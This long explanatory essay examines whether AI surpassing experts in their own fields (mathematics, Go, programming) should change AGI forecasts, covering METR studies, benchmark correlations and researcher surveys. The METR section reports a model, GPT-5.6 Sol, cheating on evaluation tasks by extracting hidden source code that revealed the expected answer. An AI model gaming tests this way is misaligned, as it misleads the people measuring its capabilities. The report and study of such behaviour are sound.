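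Go players who followed the research had some warning. About a year before the match, Grace (2015) published a chart in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that showed Go programs getting close to the best players. Grace was writing for AI Impacts, a project that studies AI progress, and wanted to know how long AI takes to get from weak human performance to the best. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project prompted by a question from AI Impacts, adds figures for poker and image recognition.

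| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than Kasparov | About 40 years |
| Backgammon | Beginner | Best players | About 20 years |
| Limit Texas hold 'em poker | Better than average | Unbeatable | 18 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | Twice the human error rate | Half the human error rate | 4 years |

The starting levels differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. The poker figure is especially rough because programmers mostly tested their programs against professionals and rarely against ordinary players.

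Computers overtook beginners at chess decades before they overtook the world champion, so there was no single date when AI surpassed human players. They could have overtaken a mediocre player in the 1970s or 1980s, and they overtook Kasparov in 1997. Top players therefore get the most warning, if they pay attention to how machines do against weaker players.

In 2015 Grace thought this slow progress was some evidence that a general AI would also take a while to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. She also gave reasons it might go faster, such as better algorithms mattering more for general AI than they had for chess. Progress in mathematics has been much faster than it was in chess. In August 2023, ChatGPT still failed about a fifth of the school problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's study. Three years later, an OpenAI system solved a problem that had been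 open for about 90 years. The two systems were very different, and the later one had far more computing power, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the speed of progress. But a mathematician who had tried ChatGPT in 2023 and then ignored AI for three years would have missed nearly all of that progress.

### Mathematicians and the Navier–Stokes proof

The 90-year-old question was whether a fluid flow that starts smooth always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the smoothness can break down. If the proof holds up, it is easily the most important one an AI has produced so far, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize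 Problems* (2026). One mathematician compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes a more mixed reaction among other specialists. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, said everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already getting close with the help of AI tools. OpenAI joined in after hearing rumours on September 1 that others had solved two of the problems. It ran about 10,000 AI agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, at a cost NPR puts at roughly $6 million to $10 million.

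Expert knowledge made the achievement look smaller in some ways. A newspaper reader would have learned that a machine had solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 90 years. Specialists also knew that two people had been close to solving it when the machine overtook them, and they could ask how original its proof was. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI, or possibly its agents, knew far more about his and Alpöge's approach than the company has admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Buckmaster has an obvious interest in the dispute, but hardly anyone outside the field would have known to raise the question.

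Most mathematicians think the proof is correct, because OpenAI also published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. But they have learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his research, told NPR that the 166-page paper was "not written for humans" and didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones.

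Specialists then found a problem that few other readers could have noticed. On October 6 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. That would leave the main result intact. But anyone told that a computer had checked "the proof" would have wrongly assumed that this meant the one in the paper.

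More results followed faster than people could read them. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts as 706 significant results. Later that month, OpenAI said that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem, about the theory physicists use to describe some of the fundamental forces. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outside mathematicians couldn't use their expertise to assess it.

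Many mathematicians have changed their minds about what AI can do in their field. Those who spoke to NPR said that, over about six months, language models had begun for the first time to produce results that could lead to new discoveries. When mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London at the end of October, some were already nostalgic for early 2026, when people still led the field.

Mathematicians' main complaint is now that AI proofs don't help people understand anything. They had said beforehand that they wanted more than answers, so they don't seem to be changing the standard after a machine has met it. In March 2026 Terence Tao of UCLA said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving one should require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing ones. An AI could solve such a problem without providing either, and so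 disappoint him by a standard he had stated months earlier.

### When the experts can't follow the work

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how regularly prime numbers occur. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found one, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The same day, he and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

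Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes him as saying that Claude then "far outpaced me". He warned that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". That is a striking remark from an expert about a proof he helped produce, though he works for the company that makes Claude.

Understanding AI reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the code and found every step valid. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was right. But Lean can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times reported a few days later that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet said they had done this. The new Navier–Stokes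 proof had received no outside check, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

An expert in this position has much less of an advantage over everyone else. Knuth could follow all 31 of Claude's attempts and say which ideas were old and which were clever. But Maynard's confidence in the Riemann proof comes largely from software, and nobody can say how original the proof is until somebody understands it. Even the difficulty of the problem is now in dispute. Alpöge says the hypothesis "should be easy" and expects most of his argument to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

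Mathematicians also disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge by comparing the proof to a book in a library that holds every possible book. He argued that Alpöge had found the right book without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

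An expert's judgement of AI seems most useful while AI is near the expert's level. There isn't much to judge when AI is far below that level, and once it is far above, the expert may be able to confirm that an answer is right but not say what finding it required.

### A physicist who asks for more

The physicist who described the pattern says he knows he risks repeating it, but he accepts the risk because he thinks his old field is special. Researchers in that field, scattering amplitudes, calculate what happens when particles collide. He dismisses the AI results there so far as student-level work. He will worry when AI solves one of the field's big outstanding problems, such as determining whether the theory N=8 supergravity gives infinite answers at seven "loops", or completing a six-particle calculation to nine loops in the theory N=4 super Yang–Mills.

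The number of loops roughly measures how precise a calculation is, and the work typically grows exponentially or even factorially with that number. If it grew factorially, going from seven loops to nine would take 72 times as much work (9 × 8). Researchers already know methods that would solve these problems in principle, but no computer is powerful enough to run them. He therefore wants an AI to solve one with the computing resources of an ordinary academic.

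Apart from loyalty to his field, he made this choice because it bears on an argument about the dangers of AI. Many frightening stories about AI involve designing tiny self-replicating machines or simulating human minds, and critics reply that these would take more computing power than anyone could build. An AI that found a way around a similar computing limit in physics would weaken that reply. He also stated his test in advance, so he can't easily change it later unnoticed.

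But his test is a poor one for AGI. No physicist has solved these problems, so a system could match human experts at every kind of work and still fail. The test is better suited to his actual question of how frightened people should be of what a very capable AI could do. An AI might find a shortcut for one family of calculations without being able to simulate anybody's mind.

Carlsmith's argument about changing one's mind early also applies to him. His phrase "I'll really start to worry" suggests that a pass would worry him much more, so he should be somewhat worried already unless he thinks a pass is unlikely.

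### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers have used AI in their daily work more than people in most other professions, and many say a change came in late 2025. Simon Willison said in a 2026 conference talk that coding agents had become good enough in November 2025 to do real work, so he started new projects to find out how far he could push the agents (*The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, 2026).

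Earlier that year, METR had tested how well programmers judge such things. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were well established and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

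For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results correspond to these times:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | 76 minutes |
| Estimate by the developers afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers' estimates were closer than the outside experts', so knowing the work helped a little. But even after weeks of experience, they believed that AI had cut their working time by a fifth, when it had increased it by about that much. The screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

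The developers predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they couldn't observe how long a task would have taken under the other condition, because they did each task only once. Knuth could make that comparison because he had already spent weeks on his problem without AI. Knowing a field helps more in judging the quality of finished work than in judging how much an AI contributed along the way.

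This was a small study of an unusual group, and its uncertainty ranged from 2% more time to 39% more. Becker and colleagues say that AI might well have helped people on smaller projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models could help these developers too.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the August 2025 experiment using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers took an estimated 18% *less* time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges include zero. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

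The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true time saving is likely larger than these estimates. The programmers who felt much faster in early 2026 may have been right. But developers also felt faster a year earlier, when AI was making them slower, so that feeling alone is weak evidence.

### Whether experience changes anyone's view of AGI

The word "only" in the popular claim is wrong, because people can find AI impressive well before it surpasses experts. The chatbots that surprised Carlsmith in early 2023 were well below expert level in most fields, and the developers in METR's first trial were enthusiastic about tools that slowed them down.

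The weaker claim that being overtaken in one's own field is *especially* persuasive is more plausible. Knuth's account and how quickly mathematicians changed their minds both support it. But published accounts are a biased sample. Suppose that 1,000 experts try an AI on their own work and it astonishes 100 of them. If half of those 100 write about it, and only 1% of the other 900 do, there will be 50 accounts of astonishment and nine of indifference. A reader of these accounts would think the AI had astonished about 85% of the experts, when it had astonished 10%.

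Surveys avoid part of this problem. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work. They typically said AI had multiplied it by 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question. People who used AI more reported larger gains, perhaps because experience persuaded them or because people who already find AI useful use it more. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

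The survey also has a selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Its questions were about productivity, which can rise a lot without changing anyone's view of AGI. An accountant who processes twice as many invoices with AI might conclude that AGI is near, or only that the software handles invoices well.

Researchers could test this directly by asking experts in many fields when they expect AGI, waiting for AI to solve an important problem in some of those fields, and then asking everyone again. If the claim is right, forecasts should change most among the experts whose own field was affected, even though everyone had read the same news. Neither METR's studies nor the accounts by Knuth and the mathematicians can show this, because none recorded the same person's AGI forecast before and after. METR wants to survey the same workers again over time, and adding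 a question about AGI would be an easy way to start.

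## What success in one field says about general capability

An expert who expects AGI sooner because AI has solved a problem in one field is treating that success as evidence about every other field. How good the evidence is depends on how much likelier the success was if the system is broadly capable than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, turns this comparison into a new estimate:

$$\frac{P(G\mid M)}{P(\text{not }G\mid M)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(M\mid G)}{P(M\mid \text{not }G)}$$

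Here *G* is the claim that the system is broadly capable and *M* is the milestone. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that a system is broadly capable, which is odds of 1 to 9. These invented figures show what two different milestones would do to that estimate:

| | Chance of success if broadly capable | Chance of success if not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
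|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% |
| Milestone B | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% |

A broadly capable system is more likely to reach milestone B than milestone A, but reaching B hardly changes the estimate of a system's general capability, because most narrow systems would reach it too. Debates about a milestone should focus on whether a system could have reached it without being good at much else, rather than on how hard it was, which is what people usually argue about.

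### Chess as a weak signal

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. They thought a machine without much general ability had little chance of playing well. This was reasonable at the time. A chess game can continue in far too many ways for any machine to examine them all, and human masters cope by judging which few moves deserve attention. A machine would presumably need similar judgement.

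Deep Blue needed little general capability to beat Kasparov 3½–2½ at chess in May 1997. It used custom chips to examine around 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. The chips generated chess moves, and the formula gave points for things like a safe king, so neither was any use for another task, even draughts.

The mistake in 1958 was to underestimate the chance that a narrow machine would succeed at chess. With enough money, fast enough chips and expert advice, that chance turned out to be high. A narrow machine was therefore almost as likely to succeed as a general one, which means the likelihood ratio was close to 1. People in 1997 also had more direct evidence, because Deep Blue's engineers could explain how it worked. Anyone who knew how it worked could see that its victory revealed very little about general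 intelligence, though it revealed a lot about chess.

### AlphaGo and the resources behind it

AlphaGo's designers said it used more general methods than Deep Blue. Miles Brundage tested that claim in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* in March 2016, the day before the match with Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games. Brundage found this impressive, but wanted to adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding what it meant.

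The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, and was probably only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, and the extra hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional strength. AlphaGo had also learned from a large collection of Go games played online. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, some of them experts in computer Go, while Facebook had one or two working on a rival program.

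Each of these advantages makes it more likely that a narrow system could win, and so lowers the likelihood ratio. Brundage contrasts what happened with an imaginary case in which DeepMind got the same result at Go using the learning program it had already built for Atari video games. That would have been much better evidence of generality.

Brundage concluded that progress so far had mostly produced "general approaches for building narrow systems", which needn't bring general systems much closer. Later events support the distinction. He had said that he would think more of the methods if a program could reach this level just by playing against itself, and DeepMind built such a program in 2017. Its next program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. The method was fairly general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. The copy that played Go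 couldn't play chess, and each copy was as narrow as Deep Blue.

### Milestones reached by general-purpose models

Nobody built Claude Opus 4.6 to solve Donald Knuth's problem about round trips through a cube, and it can also draft a letter or fix a program. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 also came from a model that can do other work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, and that OpenAI also showed it laying out circuit boards and writing code for 3D designs.

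We know before testing a model like this that it isn't limited to one skill, as a chess machine is. But it may have many skills with large gaps between them rather than broad capability, and that is much harder to rule out. Such a model could easily do well on any one test, especially one its developer chose to publicise.

There is good evidence that AI models have gaps in their abilities. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, identifies that model as Claude Opus 5.5. Astra scored 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance. Yet OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra quoted an executive at a legal AI company who said that it approached legal work as "a discerning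 lawyer" would.

Both could be right, since a model can help a lawyer a lot without being able to finish an eight-hour task alone. The executive's company sells legal AI, but the 14 startups that supplied GDPx's tasks also have a commercial interest, since they sell training data to AI companies. Safety filters also lowered some scores, and Astra would have come first if the three affected fields were excluded. None of this explains the zeros in law, where the filters didn't interfere. Astra's success in unfamiliar games poorly predicted its results in law.

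### Whether scores in different fields rise together

If models that do well in one field usually do well in others, a single success should tell us something about a model's ability in other fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compares to an IQ test, is based on the assumption that abilities are related in this way. It combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, even though no model has been tested on all of them.

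Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Suppose models A and B take one test, and B and C take another. B's two results show how much harder one test is than the other, which makes it possible to compare A with C. With enough overlaps of this kind, a computer can estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on the same scale. The formula is:

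$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below should score 12%.

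Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. With a single number for each model, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The remaining variation suggests some specialisation. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on images.

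But the formula gives each model only one capability, so the index can't show that a model has several. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. The assumption is weaker still when humans are included in the comparison. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It uses four separate skills instead.

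In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a general factor in language models' test scores. In people, one such factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores across many mental tests. Krakauer collected results for 39 models, but only 19 had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Among those 19, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation.

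Later models are better at nearly everything, which inflates this figure. To remove the effect, Krakauer fitted a trend line to each benchmark and used only each model's distance above or below it. The general factor then accounted for 77%. So a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date also tends to be unusually good at coding.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the next six months. Krakauer thinks companies had begun to specialise. But each figure comes from only seven models, and the second group scored higher on average, so its models may have been too close to the top of some tests for real differences to show. The factor accounted for 64% of the variation among even later models, but there were only four of them.

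Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and finds that the leftover scores are mostly negatively correlated, which he reads as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. The subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. When five tests contribute about equally to the factor, a model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a positive score on one test has to be offset by negative scores on others. Even without any trade-off between skills, the correlations would average about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

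### Why a shared factor needn't be a shared ability

Across models, scores in two fields can be closely correlated even if improving one ability does nothing for the other. If translation and geometry depended on completely separate mechanisms inside a model, but both improved with more data and computing power, small models would be bad at both and large ones good at both. Children's vocabulary and shoe size are correlated for a similar reason, since both increase with age.

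Krakauer lists several ways this could happen with real models. Companies design each model to improve on the last, train their models on much of the same internet text, and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Allowing for release dates doesn't solve the problem, because a company may release a large model and a small one in the same month.

The cause of the correlation makes little difference to someone who only wants to predict a typical new model's scores. As long as companies keep improving everything at once, a model that scores high in mathematics will probably score high in coding too. The cause matters when a company changes its approach, for example by training a model heavily on mathematics alone. Its mathematics score may then rise without the others, and anyone who relies on the old correlation will overestimate the model in other fields.

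A correlation among benchmark scores is also weak evidence about abilities the benchmarks don't test. GPT-5, for example, was far better than GPT-4 at mathematics but no better at storing long-term memories.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress uses the length of tasks instead of an abstract score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

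1. METR assembles more than 100 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks.
3. It runs each AI model six times on every task and checks for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.
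5. It finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve is another S-shape:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found an average β of about 0.6. For a model with a two-hour horizon, that gives these chances of success:

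| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same model's 80% horizon would be only about 24 minutes. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a horizon also isn't the length of time a model can work unattended. The professionals were new to each task, so two hours of their work is closer to a new contractor's than to an experienced employee's.

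Even within software, an agent's time horizon doesn't show how unevenly it performs on tasks of similar length. METR's example is a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks in the original study took people at most 16 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any task METR has tested, and a small change in the results can change the estimate a lot.

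A month later, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. The tasks and the cheating made the measurements unreliable, so they don't show that progress had stopped.

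Time horizons agree well with the capability index that Ho and colleagues describe, which accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon across models with both measures. The two measures may not be independent, though. *General capability and capabilities generally* warns that the choice of benchmarks depends on what models can do at the time. Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, but a shared flaw in measurement could explain that as well as a real change could.

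### Time horizons outside software

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), researchers estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks:

| Type of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
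| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

A fifty-fold gap is fewer than six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was a little under two years behind. The self-driving figure is a bigger problem for the view that all fields will follow mathematics. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows only 2.3-fold.

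These estimates are rough, because METR had only an overall score for many of the benchmarks and had to assume the value of β. The computer-use results are also old. Better data would not make the method work for videos, because a time horizon is meaningful only where longer tasks are harder for AI, and models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones.

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* also points out that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, yet has failed at computer tasks that take people about two minutes. A one-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that AI can do everything a person does in an hour, or even in ten minutes.

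### Whether checkable work leads the rest

AI companies are likely to make faster progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code that must pass a test or a sum with a known answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research topic, because the choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

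Recent tests fit this explanation. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models continued to improve exponentially on some of the tasks with checkable results. But they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when they designed new tests for AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

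Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with models producing no useful designs, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Either way, models' judgement seems to be improving but still poor.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's wider conclusions, because Anthropic redacted it. Even if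 benchmark scores are rising nearly twice as fast, the models' judgement needn't be improving twice as fast.

Nobody has measured the gap well. The writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts, including time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index, with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI's performance on real work inside the two companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds the forecasts greatly overstate the length of task that AI can complete. He also argues that the gap is widening, because between June and October OpenAI's real-work horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

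His comparison is between an extrapolation and a measurement, and real work differs from benchmarks not only in how easy it is to check but also in its dependence on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people. Ease of checking can't explain every difference between fields either, since a computer can also mark the computer-use tasks on which models were 40 to 100 times behind. The cleanest evidence comes from METR, which found that models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A program can pass every automatic test and still need changes before a colleague would accept it.

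### What makes a milestone informative

Reaching a milestone is stronger evidence of general capability when a narrow or patchy system would be unlikely to reach it. The evidence is stronger if the developer did no special training for the milestone, if the tasks vary, if the material is new to the system, and if the same system also does other things.

| Milestone | Special preparation | Variety of tasks | New material | Other abilities |
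|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | Chips and scoring formula built for chess | One game | New positions, familiar rules | None |
| AlphaGo beats Lee | Training on Go, with expert designers | One game | New positions, familiar rules | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 solves Knuth's problem | None known | One problem | A general rule Knuth hadn't found | Many |
| GPT-6 Astra does well on ARC-AGI-3 | Unknown | Many games in one format | Private games | Many |

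The two recent milestones are more informative than the older ones, but neither has all four features. Knuth's problem is a single piece of mathematics, in a field where models were already strong and a computer could check each attempt. ARC-AGI-3 has more variety, but every task is a small grid game, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games.

Who chooses the tasks matters as much as how many there are. Suppose a broadly capable system would pass tests in 90% of fields and a patchy one in 40%. If an outsider picks three fields at random after training has finished, the broad system will pass all three about 73% of the time and the patchy one about 6%. The likelihood ratio is about 11, so passing all three would raise a 10% estimate that the system is broadly capable to 56%. If the developer picks three fields where it already knows its system will pass, either kind of system would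 pass, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

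## How forecasters use milestones and how their forecasts have fared

Anyone who puts a date on AGI has to choose what counts as its arrival, and a small change in wording can move the date by decades. The dates mentioned earlier, 2047 for machines that do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, came from two very similar questions in one survey.

### Every task or every occupation

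*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran for AI Impacts in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Of these, 1,714 estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In response to a different question, 774 people estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

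Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to doing so. Yet the dates that Grace and colleagues calculated for these two milestones were 69 years apart. For each milestone, they fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average probability reached 50%.

The gap appears in every round of the AI Impacts survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which 352 researchers gave even odds of full automation within 122 years. The latest round dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the latest survey's main figures.

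| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The latest figures come from 1,580 respondents, about 10% of the people invited. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws on. The answers also predate GPT-5, so they are little evidence of how researchers have reacted to the progress of 2025 and 2026.

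Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and thinking about a real surgeon may remind people of obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation", or forget the instruction to ignore adoption. That last mistake is easy to make. In a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the question expressly excluded it. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and RAND staff checked it.)

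The forecast date for HLMI also depends on how the question is asked. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, or by about 2040, while the second group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

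A single year is therefore a poor summary of these surveys. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions about tasks and occupations and suggests reporting a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range conveys the respondents' uncertainty better than "2047" does.

The surveys also suggest that people don't work out their date for AGI by adding up narrower milestones. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Over the same year, the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys may well have made these researchers feel much closer to AGI without much changing their forecasts for specific tasks.

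### Questions with several conditions

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, avoids vague wording by using a list of tests. Its question about "weakly general AI" asks when a single system will do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
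- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

A single system must pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever test it passes last. If each test had an 80% chance of success by some year, and the chances were independent, a system would have only a 41% chance of passing all four. The real figure would be higher, because a better model is more likely to pass each test. The date also depends on whether anyone runs the tests, and a company has little to gain from teaching its newest model to play a game from 1984.

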